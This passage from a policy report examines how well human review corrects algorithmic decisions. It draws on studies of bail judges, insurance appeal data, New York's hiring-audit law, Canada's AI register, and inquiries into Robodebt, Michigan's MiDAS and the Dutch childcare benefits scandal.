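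Public scrutiny did not improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. In laboratory studies, people made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy. Voters seem to hold judges accountable for something other than accuracy, probably for notorious crimes committed by released defendants.

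In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommendations of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to the protection a recommendation gives judges, who can point to it if a released defendant offends.

In sentencing, judges have legitimate reasons to depart from a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced to divert low-risk offenders from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, judges often overrode the tool, and its influence declined over time. Departures linked to age, marital status and employment tended to be lenient. A judge who thinks a young offender deserves a second chance despite a higher risk is not making an error of prediction. However, Black offenders received longer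 sentences than the tool's advice implied, which is hard to justify by any legitimate purpose. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool consistently would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

Imai and colleagues ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judges. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, in 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges without it, and this held across gender and race.

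Ben-Michael and colleagues later compared the tool's recommendations with judges' unaided decisions. The recommendations produced more errors, mainly by calling for unnecessary cash bail. Judges who had the score evidently avoided most of the harm that always following the recommendations would have caused, but they gained no measurable benefit from having it.

This result seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that judges mostly did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The tools and courts differed, though, and a judge's overrides are more useful when the tool is weaker than the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show no sign of relying too much on risk tools. That may be true of the American courts they reviewed, but the Polish and Spanish records suggest that it is not true of offices where staff have a few minutes per case and less independence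 than a judge.

### Appeals against denied medical care

Appeals are another form of human review, and the best figures on them come from health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are privately run versions of Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. They require advance approval for many treatments. Some insurers use AI to review requests for approval, but the published figures do not separate out the denials that involved AI.

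In 2025, the latest year with data, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard prior authorization requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Insurers did not have to report how many appeals they received, so 2024 is the latest year with both an appeal rate and a reversal rate. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed.

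It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, more persistent doctors or more expensive treatments at stake. Nobody re-examined the other 3.6 million denials, and the total depends almost entirely on them:

| Assumed share of unappealed denials that a review would reverse | Reversible denials in total | Share of these that appeals corrected |
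|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 million | 100% |
| 20% | 1.11 million | 34% |
| 80.7%, as among appeals | 3.31 million | 11.5% |

The last column gives d for the whole appeals system, and the published data are compatible with almost any value there. A reversal does not prove that the original decision was careless. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal.

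The design of the appeal also affects how often insurers reverse their denials. The 2025 reversal rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, unlike the other two programmes, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that federal inspectors have suggested this makes insurers look more closely at the first appeal. A low reversal rate may therefore mean that the original decisions were good or that the insurer is reviewing its own work leniently.

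### Reviewing every case or only contested ones

Colorado, the United Kingdom and the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent all rely on the affected person to request a review. The loan model with a 5% error rate can illustrate what such reviews can achieve. Suppose it refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, 300 of them wrongly, and wrongly approves another 200. Appeals come from 12% of the wrongly refused applicants and 6% of the rightly refused. The appeals officer hears the applicant's side. Of the refusals they hear, they correct 80% of the wrongful ones and mistakenly reverse 10% of the justified ones. For comparison, a reviewer who checks every file has the same rates as in the earlier calculation, a d of 40% and an f of 3%.

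| | Review of every file | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 10,000 | 138 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 29 |
| Errors created | 285 | 10 |
| Errors remaining (500 without review) | 585 | 481 |

Review on request results in fewer errors here because it leaves most correct decisions alone. If the reviewer of every file had an f of 1%, reviewing every file would be better, with only 395 errors remaining. Review on request also leaves 271 of the 300 wrongly refused applicants without a loan, however good the appeals officer is. Helping them requires finding them without waiting for a request.

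A law could require organisations to have an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals. If the reviewer found that 20% of a 400-file sample were wrong, the organisation could estimate the share of all uncontested refusals that were wrong to within about four percentage points. It could then correct the model or reopen similar cases. None of the laws described earlier expressly requires such a sample. Medicare's automatic second stage is a partial substitute, but it helps only people who have already made a first appeal.

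### Why experienced staff sometimes did better than experimental subjects

The hotline screeners caught errors under conditions where many experimental subjects did not. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why, but they suggest several reasons after talking to county staff. The screeners heard the call and could open the public records the system used to calculate the score. When the system counted a family's earlier cases as zero, the correct number was still on file. Participants in the early risk-score experiments had only a short profile, most of which the model had already used.

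The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. The tool displayed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded screeners they did not need to check the original records. The experiments on explanations suggest that either could happen.

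Experience alone is evidently not enough, since most of the bail judges were experienced and still made poor decisions when they overrode the algorithm. The type of error a reviewer is trying to correct probably matters more. Screeners can correct a factual error when they find an earlier abuse case that the system missed. A judge who expects a defendant to flee is instead making a competing prediction, and people are often worse at prediction than statistical models. Judges, like loan clerks, also never learn which of their refusals were wrong.

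The difficulty of overriding the system does not explain the differences either. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a report marked for investigation, and they still closed a third of them. Polish counsellors almost never overrode their system, although they only had to type a justification. But the counsellors had about five minutes per person and their supervisors could see every change, while the screeners had time to look at the records.

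The Allegheny data end in December 2017, when many of the screeners had previously worked without the tool. Staff who join later may never learn to read the records for themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it. An office could test it by having new staff decide some cases before they see the score, and comparing how well they and their longer-serving colleagues spot wrong scores.

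## Audits and surveys of compliance

Few offices can show whether their reviewers are right. It is easier to check whether organisations write the documents the laws require, whether outsiders can find them, and whether anything changes as a result. The most closely studied case is New York City's hiring software law, Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023.

### What New York requires of employers

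New York City's AI hiring law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates which qualifications the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for an alternative process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

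The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that figure.

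### Why an employer's silence proves little

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for these documents as job seekers would. In autumn 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and job listings.

| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
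| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. The law does not cover an employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each employer decides for itself which duties apply.

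Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, which differ in their legal consequences:

| Possible reason | Does the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has concluded that its tool is out of scope | Only if the conclusion is wrong |
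| It sends notices by email or post | No, though it must still publish the audit |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is in scope |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Probably, since the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

The researchers also wrote to employers through Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of them may well have been right, but the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge that claim. As in California, an employer can avoid duties by giving people a larger role in the decision, and applicants cannot see how large that role is.

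The sample over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. Because the students did not apply for any jobs, they also could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### What the published audits leave out

The audits in the Cornell study contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Selective publication may explain much of the low count. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has a financial reason not to post an audit, because a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost much more than the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

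*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable picture. The team, which includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every audit it could locate up to November 2024 and found 116 in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

Even the good ratios are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, it advanced 45 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in this kind of worst case, and 28% under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others.

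The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so the audit an employer posts may include few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. Some of these used applicant scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how a tool treats real people.

The audits are also hard to follow over time. Employers or their auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer still uses the tool.

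The audits test the software's selections or scores, not the final choices of the recruiters who see them. No law requires employers to disclose how biased their human reviewers are, so a candidate who asks for a human alternative cannot know whether it would be fairer.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

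The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

The review covered 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so it left out every employer that had published nothing. It was therefore more likely to catch a company that had published a flawed audit than one that had ignored the law.

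In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The first point is weak, since the department had hardly looked. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

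The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities.

More staff would help but would not solve the problem of scope. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a central public collection and keep the old ones available, which would make existing audits easy to find. To interpret a missing audit, the city would also need a short declaration from every employer that uses scoring software, including those that consider themselves exempt, with their reasons.

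### Canada's assessments and its register

Canadian federal departments have less room to exempt themselves than New York employers, because they must do an assessment even if the software only assists an official. They were still slow to start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* repeated an early newspaper report that only one assessment existed, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven by December 2023, according to its *CIMM* (2023). *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 across the government by August 2024, nearly half of them on immigration systems.

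In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of over 400 AI systems in 42 federal institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Comparing this total with the 22 assessments does not show how many assessments departments skipped, because the counts are 15 months apart and many of the systems never decide anything about a person. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems serve internal purposes and 44% were still in development.

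Law professor Scassa pointed out in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some assessments were on the public portal. Scassa suggested that the register link to each available assessment, or at least state whether a system has had one. The Canadian government consulted the public on improvements from January to March 2026, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

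The register is also probably incomplete. It lists only 42 institutions, while Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies. According to the Government of Canada, officials assembled the first version partly from published assessments and partly from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. This suggests that the government had no full list of its own.

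The register entries contain little information about whether officials can correct these systems. Das and colleagues found that the entries describe the technology and the expected savings but rarely include how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure. Many list no limitations. The researchers studied only the entries, so some departments may train their staff well without recording it.

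Treasury Board officials told Kaye that the assessments have improved, but their quality is uneven. IT departments often wrote the early ones, and computer specialists may know little about law or the effects on people's rights. The officials saw better results when lawyers and programme specialists took part. Government departments do not have to consult the Treasury Board's team, but doing so seems to help. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the release date of assessments, peer review and periodic review among the challenges.

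A published assessment can still help people who know how to use it. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye's organisation about a tool that sorts work permit applications from young people. The department had published an extra analysis of the tool's effects by gender and age. Lawyers, who had requested such analyses before with little success, learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. A lawyer can use this information in many cases, but an applicant without a lawyer would probably never find it.

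### Britain, the United States and Europe

The British government made algorithmic transparency records mandatory for central departments in February 2024. A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records existed as of January 2025. The number of records that departments should have published is unknown.

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems. The 2024 inventories, compiled under an earlier memorandum, initially listed more than 1,700 uses, of which agencies classed 227 as affecting rights or safety. Under the current memorandum, M-25-21, an agency can avoid the strictest practices by arguing that the software's output is not a principal basis for its caseworkers' decisions, much as a New York employer can argue that its recruiters give the score little weight. New York City's own government has a similar weakness because it relies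 on agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State New York, 2026).

Europe has no record of compliance with the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which deployers do not have to carry out until December 2027. Mantelero warned in 2024 that there was little experience with human rights assessments of AI, even though companies had long used such assessments for other projects. The Canadian experience suggests that a bank should not leave these assessments to its data scientists. Someone who handles complaints, for instance, may know about wrongful refusals that never appear in the model's accuracy figures.

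### Approval without the required documents

Requiring an assessment achieves little if nobody acts when it is missing. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose suppliers of AI scribes, which write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The province approved 20 vendors, although five had not submitted the security and privacy assessments that the tender required, and evaluators had seen errors, including invented content, in notes from most of the approved systems.

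Even when documents exist, they may not support the decision to use a system. Ontario plans to use facial recognition to verify people's identity before they can use certain online services. The vendor's test reports were based on a sample that was too small and did not represent the province's population, although the government's own directive requires representative data. The ministry did not address these problems. The Auditor General of Ontario warned that some groups may face more rejections or delays as a result.

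A doctor who signs an AI scribe's notes has the same task as a loan clerk who checks a score, even though the scribe makes no decisions about people. The province had evidence that the notes contained errors, and the remaining safeguard was for the doctor to notice them.

### What people get when they ask

Explanations are hard to audit from outside because each one usually goes to only one person. Researchers can get around this by having real customers make requests. In a 2022 study of the GDPR's right to meaningful information, Dexe, Franke and colleagues had volunteers ask 26 insurers in five European countries how the companies had set their premiums. The replies had omissions and other shortcomings. The researchers thought that differences between the language versions of the GDPR might lead to different readings of the duty.

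People who persist can get more, but it may take a court case, as it did for CK and for the Uber and Ola drivers. Few people go to court, so these cases show what the right can achieve but little about the typical reply.

Notices that employers publish without being asked are not much better. Only three of those in the Cornell study mentioned the types of data the software used. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audits explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

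### Costs, and information that providers keep

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a deployer would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. That pays for 750 to 1,200 ten-minute reviews at the €40 an hour assumed earlier for a loan clerk. Reviewing 10,000 applications this way would cost a bank about €67,000. The estimate may be realistic for a supervisor who watches overall results, but it is far too low for careful review of every file. The Commission was promoting the law and so had a reason to keep the figure low, while companies that oppose such duties have a reason to exaggerate their cost.

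Part of the cost comes from finding out how a purchased system works. Most New York employers lease their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack access to the model and training data that an audit needs. The city placed the duties on employers because it can regulate them, whereas many vendors are based elsewhere. An employer may therefore pay for a poor audit because its vendor withholds what the auditor needs. Colorado and the EU require providers to supply documentation, so deployers there can at least request it.

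### Whether assessments change anything

Critics argue that organisations fill in forms instead of making their systems safer. Das and colleagues warn that registers could become "a performative compliance exercise" that lets the public see a system but not contest it. The bias audits with random scores and Ontario's approvals support this view.

Some employers did change what they do. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some in New York had stopped using hiring tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. One employer in the Cornell study used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Applicants benefited if fair recruiters replaced a biased tool, but it is unclear whether this happened, because nobody audits the recruiters.

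A clearer example of a review that changed a project comes from English policing. In 2020, the developers of a model for predicting serious violence discovered a coding error that had made it look far more accurate than it was. After seeing the corrected results, the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police opposed further work on the model. It could do so because it had independent members who received the performance figures before deployment, whereas a bank's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) does not have to contain such figures.

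## What official inquiries into failed systems found

An official inquiry can demand internal emails and question the people who wrote them, which researchers who study published documents cannot do. Australia's royal commission on the Robodebt welfare scheme obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Such evidence can show who could have stopped a harmful decision and why they did not.

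### Dutch officials who did not know why a file was flagged

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it, DutchNews reported in *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

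An official had to review each file the system flagged by hand. But the official received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). If the applicant's nationality had raised the score, the official could easily take the flag as a sign that something in the file was wrong. Officials who see mainly flagged files also cannot tell that the model does not flag similar errors by Dutch parents.

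Reasons for each score would have helped officials judge the flags, but they would not have changed the repayment rule. The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not account for even a small part of their childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 might owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, so an official who fully understood the score could still have demanded full repayment.

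Parents, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the affair over several years. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, and the state offered at least €30,000 to each wronged parent.

### Robodebt and the averaged incomes

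Robodebt was an Australian government scheme meant to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme therefore relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads the total evenly over the period.

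The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. A student might earn A$26,000 by working for half the year and correctly report no income while on benefits in the other half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have hidden A$13,000. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

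Before Robodebt, officers investigated such discrepancies themselves and could obtain pay records from employers. The scheme removed most of that work and instead asked recipients to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. If they did not respond, the scheme applied the average, so in effect they had to prove that they did not owe the money.

Officials had identified the legal problem before the scheme began. In January and February 2015, the department responsible for social security policy warned that the law would need to change, according to the legal magazine LSJ. On 20 February, the minister signed a document that mentioned this. The proposal later put to cabinet did not disclose how the government would use averaging, and the commission found it misleading. An impact assessment would probably have raised the same objection, but the people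 who already knew of it went ahead.

Review on request also worked in many individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on income averaging, yet the scheme continued. The government could accept a tribunal's decision about one person and keep averaging other people's incomes.

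*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but that the government kept it until November 2019. The scheme ended more than four and a half years after the first internal warnings, when a court challenge established that the debts were unlawful.

By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, mainly refunds and cancelled debts.

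### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but its accusations were more serious. Its computer system, MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

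For many of these findings, no employee checked the case before the agency accused the claimant. In April 2016 the state's Auditor General found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. It then re-examined old cases, with very different results for different groups:

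| Cases re-examined | Share of fraud findings that failed |
|---|---|
| First group, results published in December 2016 | 93% |
| 14,454 further cases, reviewed by May 2017 | 47.5% |

According to the Associated Press (2017), the 93% figure applied to determinations made by the computer system, though it is often quoted as the error rate of MiDAS as a whole. The later group may therefore have included more cases that staff had handled. If so, almost half of the findings were unsupported even with human involvement.

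The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the main reason for the 6,872 reversals in the later group. In 72% of them, or about 4,900 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would seem to have earned wages in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

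The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which many employers were slow to do. Some of the people whose findings were reversed may have claimed benefits while working, but the agency lacked proof of fraud both when it accused them and when it reversed the findings.

Michigan's unemployment agency completed its review of fraud determinations in August 2017, almost four years after the first automatic findings, and was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In a letter to the state's auditors, the agency's director put the cost of replacing the computer system at $78 million (Dale, 2023).

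### What patients allege against American health insurers

Patients are suing three American insurers over tools that, they allege, replaced doctors' judgement. No court has yet decided whether this is true.

Two of the cases concern nH Predict, a tool that forecasts the care a patient will need after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, owns the tool. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to deny coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not refuse it, and that one of about 122 physicians individually reviews every case that might end in a denial.

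The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because the insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. A March *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. It required the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who make care recommendations, and on how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. These documents could show whether reviewers felt free to disagree, which job descriptions cannot show. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over which defences UnitedHealth could raise.

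A federal judge has also allowed a similar case against Humana to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that Humana relied on the tool knowing that only about 0.2% of members would appeal, as JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights* reports. The parties were still gathering evidence in July 2026, according to an *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky.

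The third case is PxDx, a system Cigna uses to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code. If the two do not match under Cigna's coverage policy, the claim goes to a doctor to approve the denial. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. If those figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on these claims.

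Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and can overturn a denial on appeal. A doctor might confirm within a second or two that two codes do not match, but would need much longer to find out that someone entered the wrong code or that the patient had an unusual need for the test.

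The judge has let two of the three original claims continue. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) schedules their arguments for October 2026 to March 2027 on whether the case can cover all affected members.

### Evidence about insurers from outside the lawsuits

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority party's staff on the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. For nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%.

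The company was introducing several automated tools in those years. Its committee minutes record that reviews with one tool took six to ten minutes less. Tests of another raised the denial rate, which the minutes attributed to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". If that is correct, the tool helped reviewers catch requests that did not qualify, but it could also have steered them towards evidence for a denial. The figures do not show whether it did, and the Senate staff do not claim to know how many denials the technology caused.

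In June 2024, naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing facilities, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, according to a federal inspector general's report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, although they may do so to avoid an independent review that could lower their quality ratings, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

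The Senate documents are most informative about incentives. In 2022 a CVS manager linked the success of an effort to send doctors fewer unnecessary cases to how often the doctors denied the cases they received. Senate staff thought this could pressure doctors to deny cases. The same year, CVS set aside a plan to require fewer advance approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". If managers treat each approval as a lost saving, giving reviewers more time per file would not make them independent.

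### What better review could and could not have fixed

| Cause | Where it appeared | Could better human review have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers did not know why the system flagged a file | Netherlands | Partly, since officials could have discounted a flag based on citizenship |
| Nobody checked a finding before it took effect | Australia, Michigan | Yes, if the checker had pay records and could drop the case |
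| Reviewers had too little time | Alleged against Cigna | Yes, if the allegation is true |
| Pay data were missing for the relevant weeks | Australia, Michigan | Only if reviewers could obtain the data or close the case without them |
| The rule was unlawful or excessively harsh | Australia, Michigan, Netherlands | No, because a reviewer who applies the rule repeats the error |
| Managers ignored warnings | Australia | No |
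| Managers valued savings from denials | CVS documents | No, unless the reviewers are independent of those managers |

If an agency tells its staff that averaged income is good evidence, they will not correct any of the errors that averaging causes, however much training or time they have. In the notation used earlier, d is zero for those errors. A legal review before launch would be a better safeguard, provided that the reviewers can block the system, unlike Robodebt's critics inside government, who could only warn.

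The Dutch case is different because human review was in place throughout. It supports Green's objection that a reviewer can make a flawed system look acceptable. Reasons for each score would have made that review more useful, but the parents also needed a court or a minister willing to change the repayment rule.

A court challenge ended income averaging in Australia, and the US labour department disallowed it in Michigan. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the harsh repayment rule for years before it changed its position. The harm lasted because these corrections came late. Until then, the Australian government treated each successful appeal as a separate mistake. A rule could require agencies to suspend similar decisions once reviewers have rejected the same method several times.

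### Amsterdam's decision to stop

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so these cases cannot show how often human review fails. If a benefits clerk had noticed an averaging error in the first week and a manager had fixed it, there would have been no inquiry. Investigators also judge past decisions knowing the outcome. Officials receive many warnings, some of which turn out to be wrong, so the 2015 warnings about Robodebt may look more decisive now than they did then.

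Amsterdam's Smart Check is a rare well-documented case of a city abandoning a model after a pilot instead of extending its use. The city built the model to help choose which welfare applications to investigate, and its staff tried to make it fair. When they piloted it on real applications, they found that it was still neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center.

The case is public because journalists requested records and the city gave them several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had evaluated applicants. Critics had argued from the beginning that no technical improvement could remove the risk to applicants' rights. The pilot gave both sides results to examine before the city relied on the system, but it did not settle that argument. After the project ended, caseworkers still chose whom to investigate, and they may have biases of their own.

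Robodebt also began as a pilot, in 2015, and the government expanded it in later budgets. Amsterdam measured whether its model treated people fairly and was prepared to abandon the model if it did not. Robodebt would have looked like a success in a pilot that measured only how much money it recovered.
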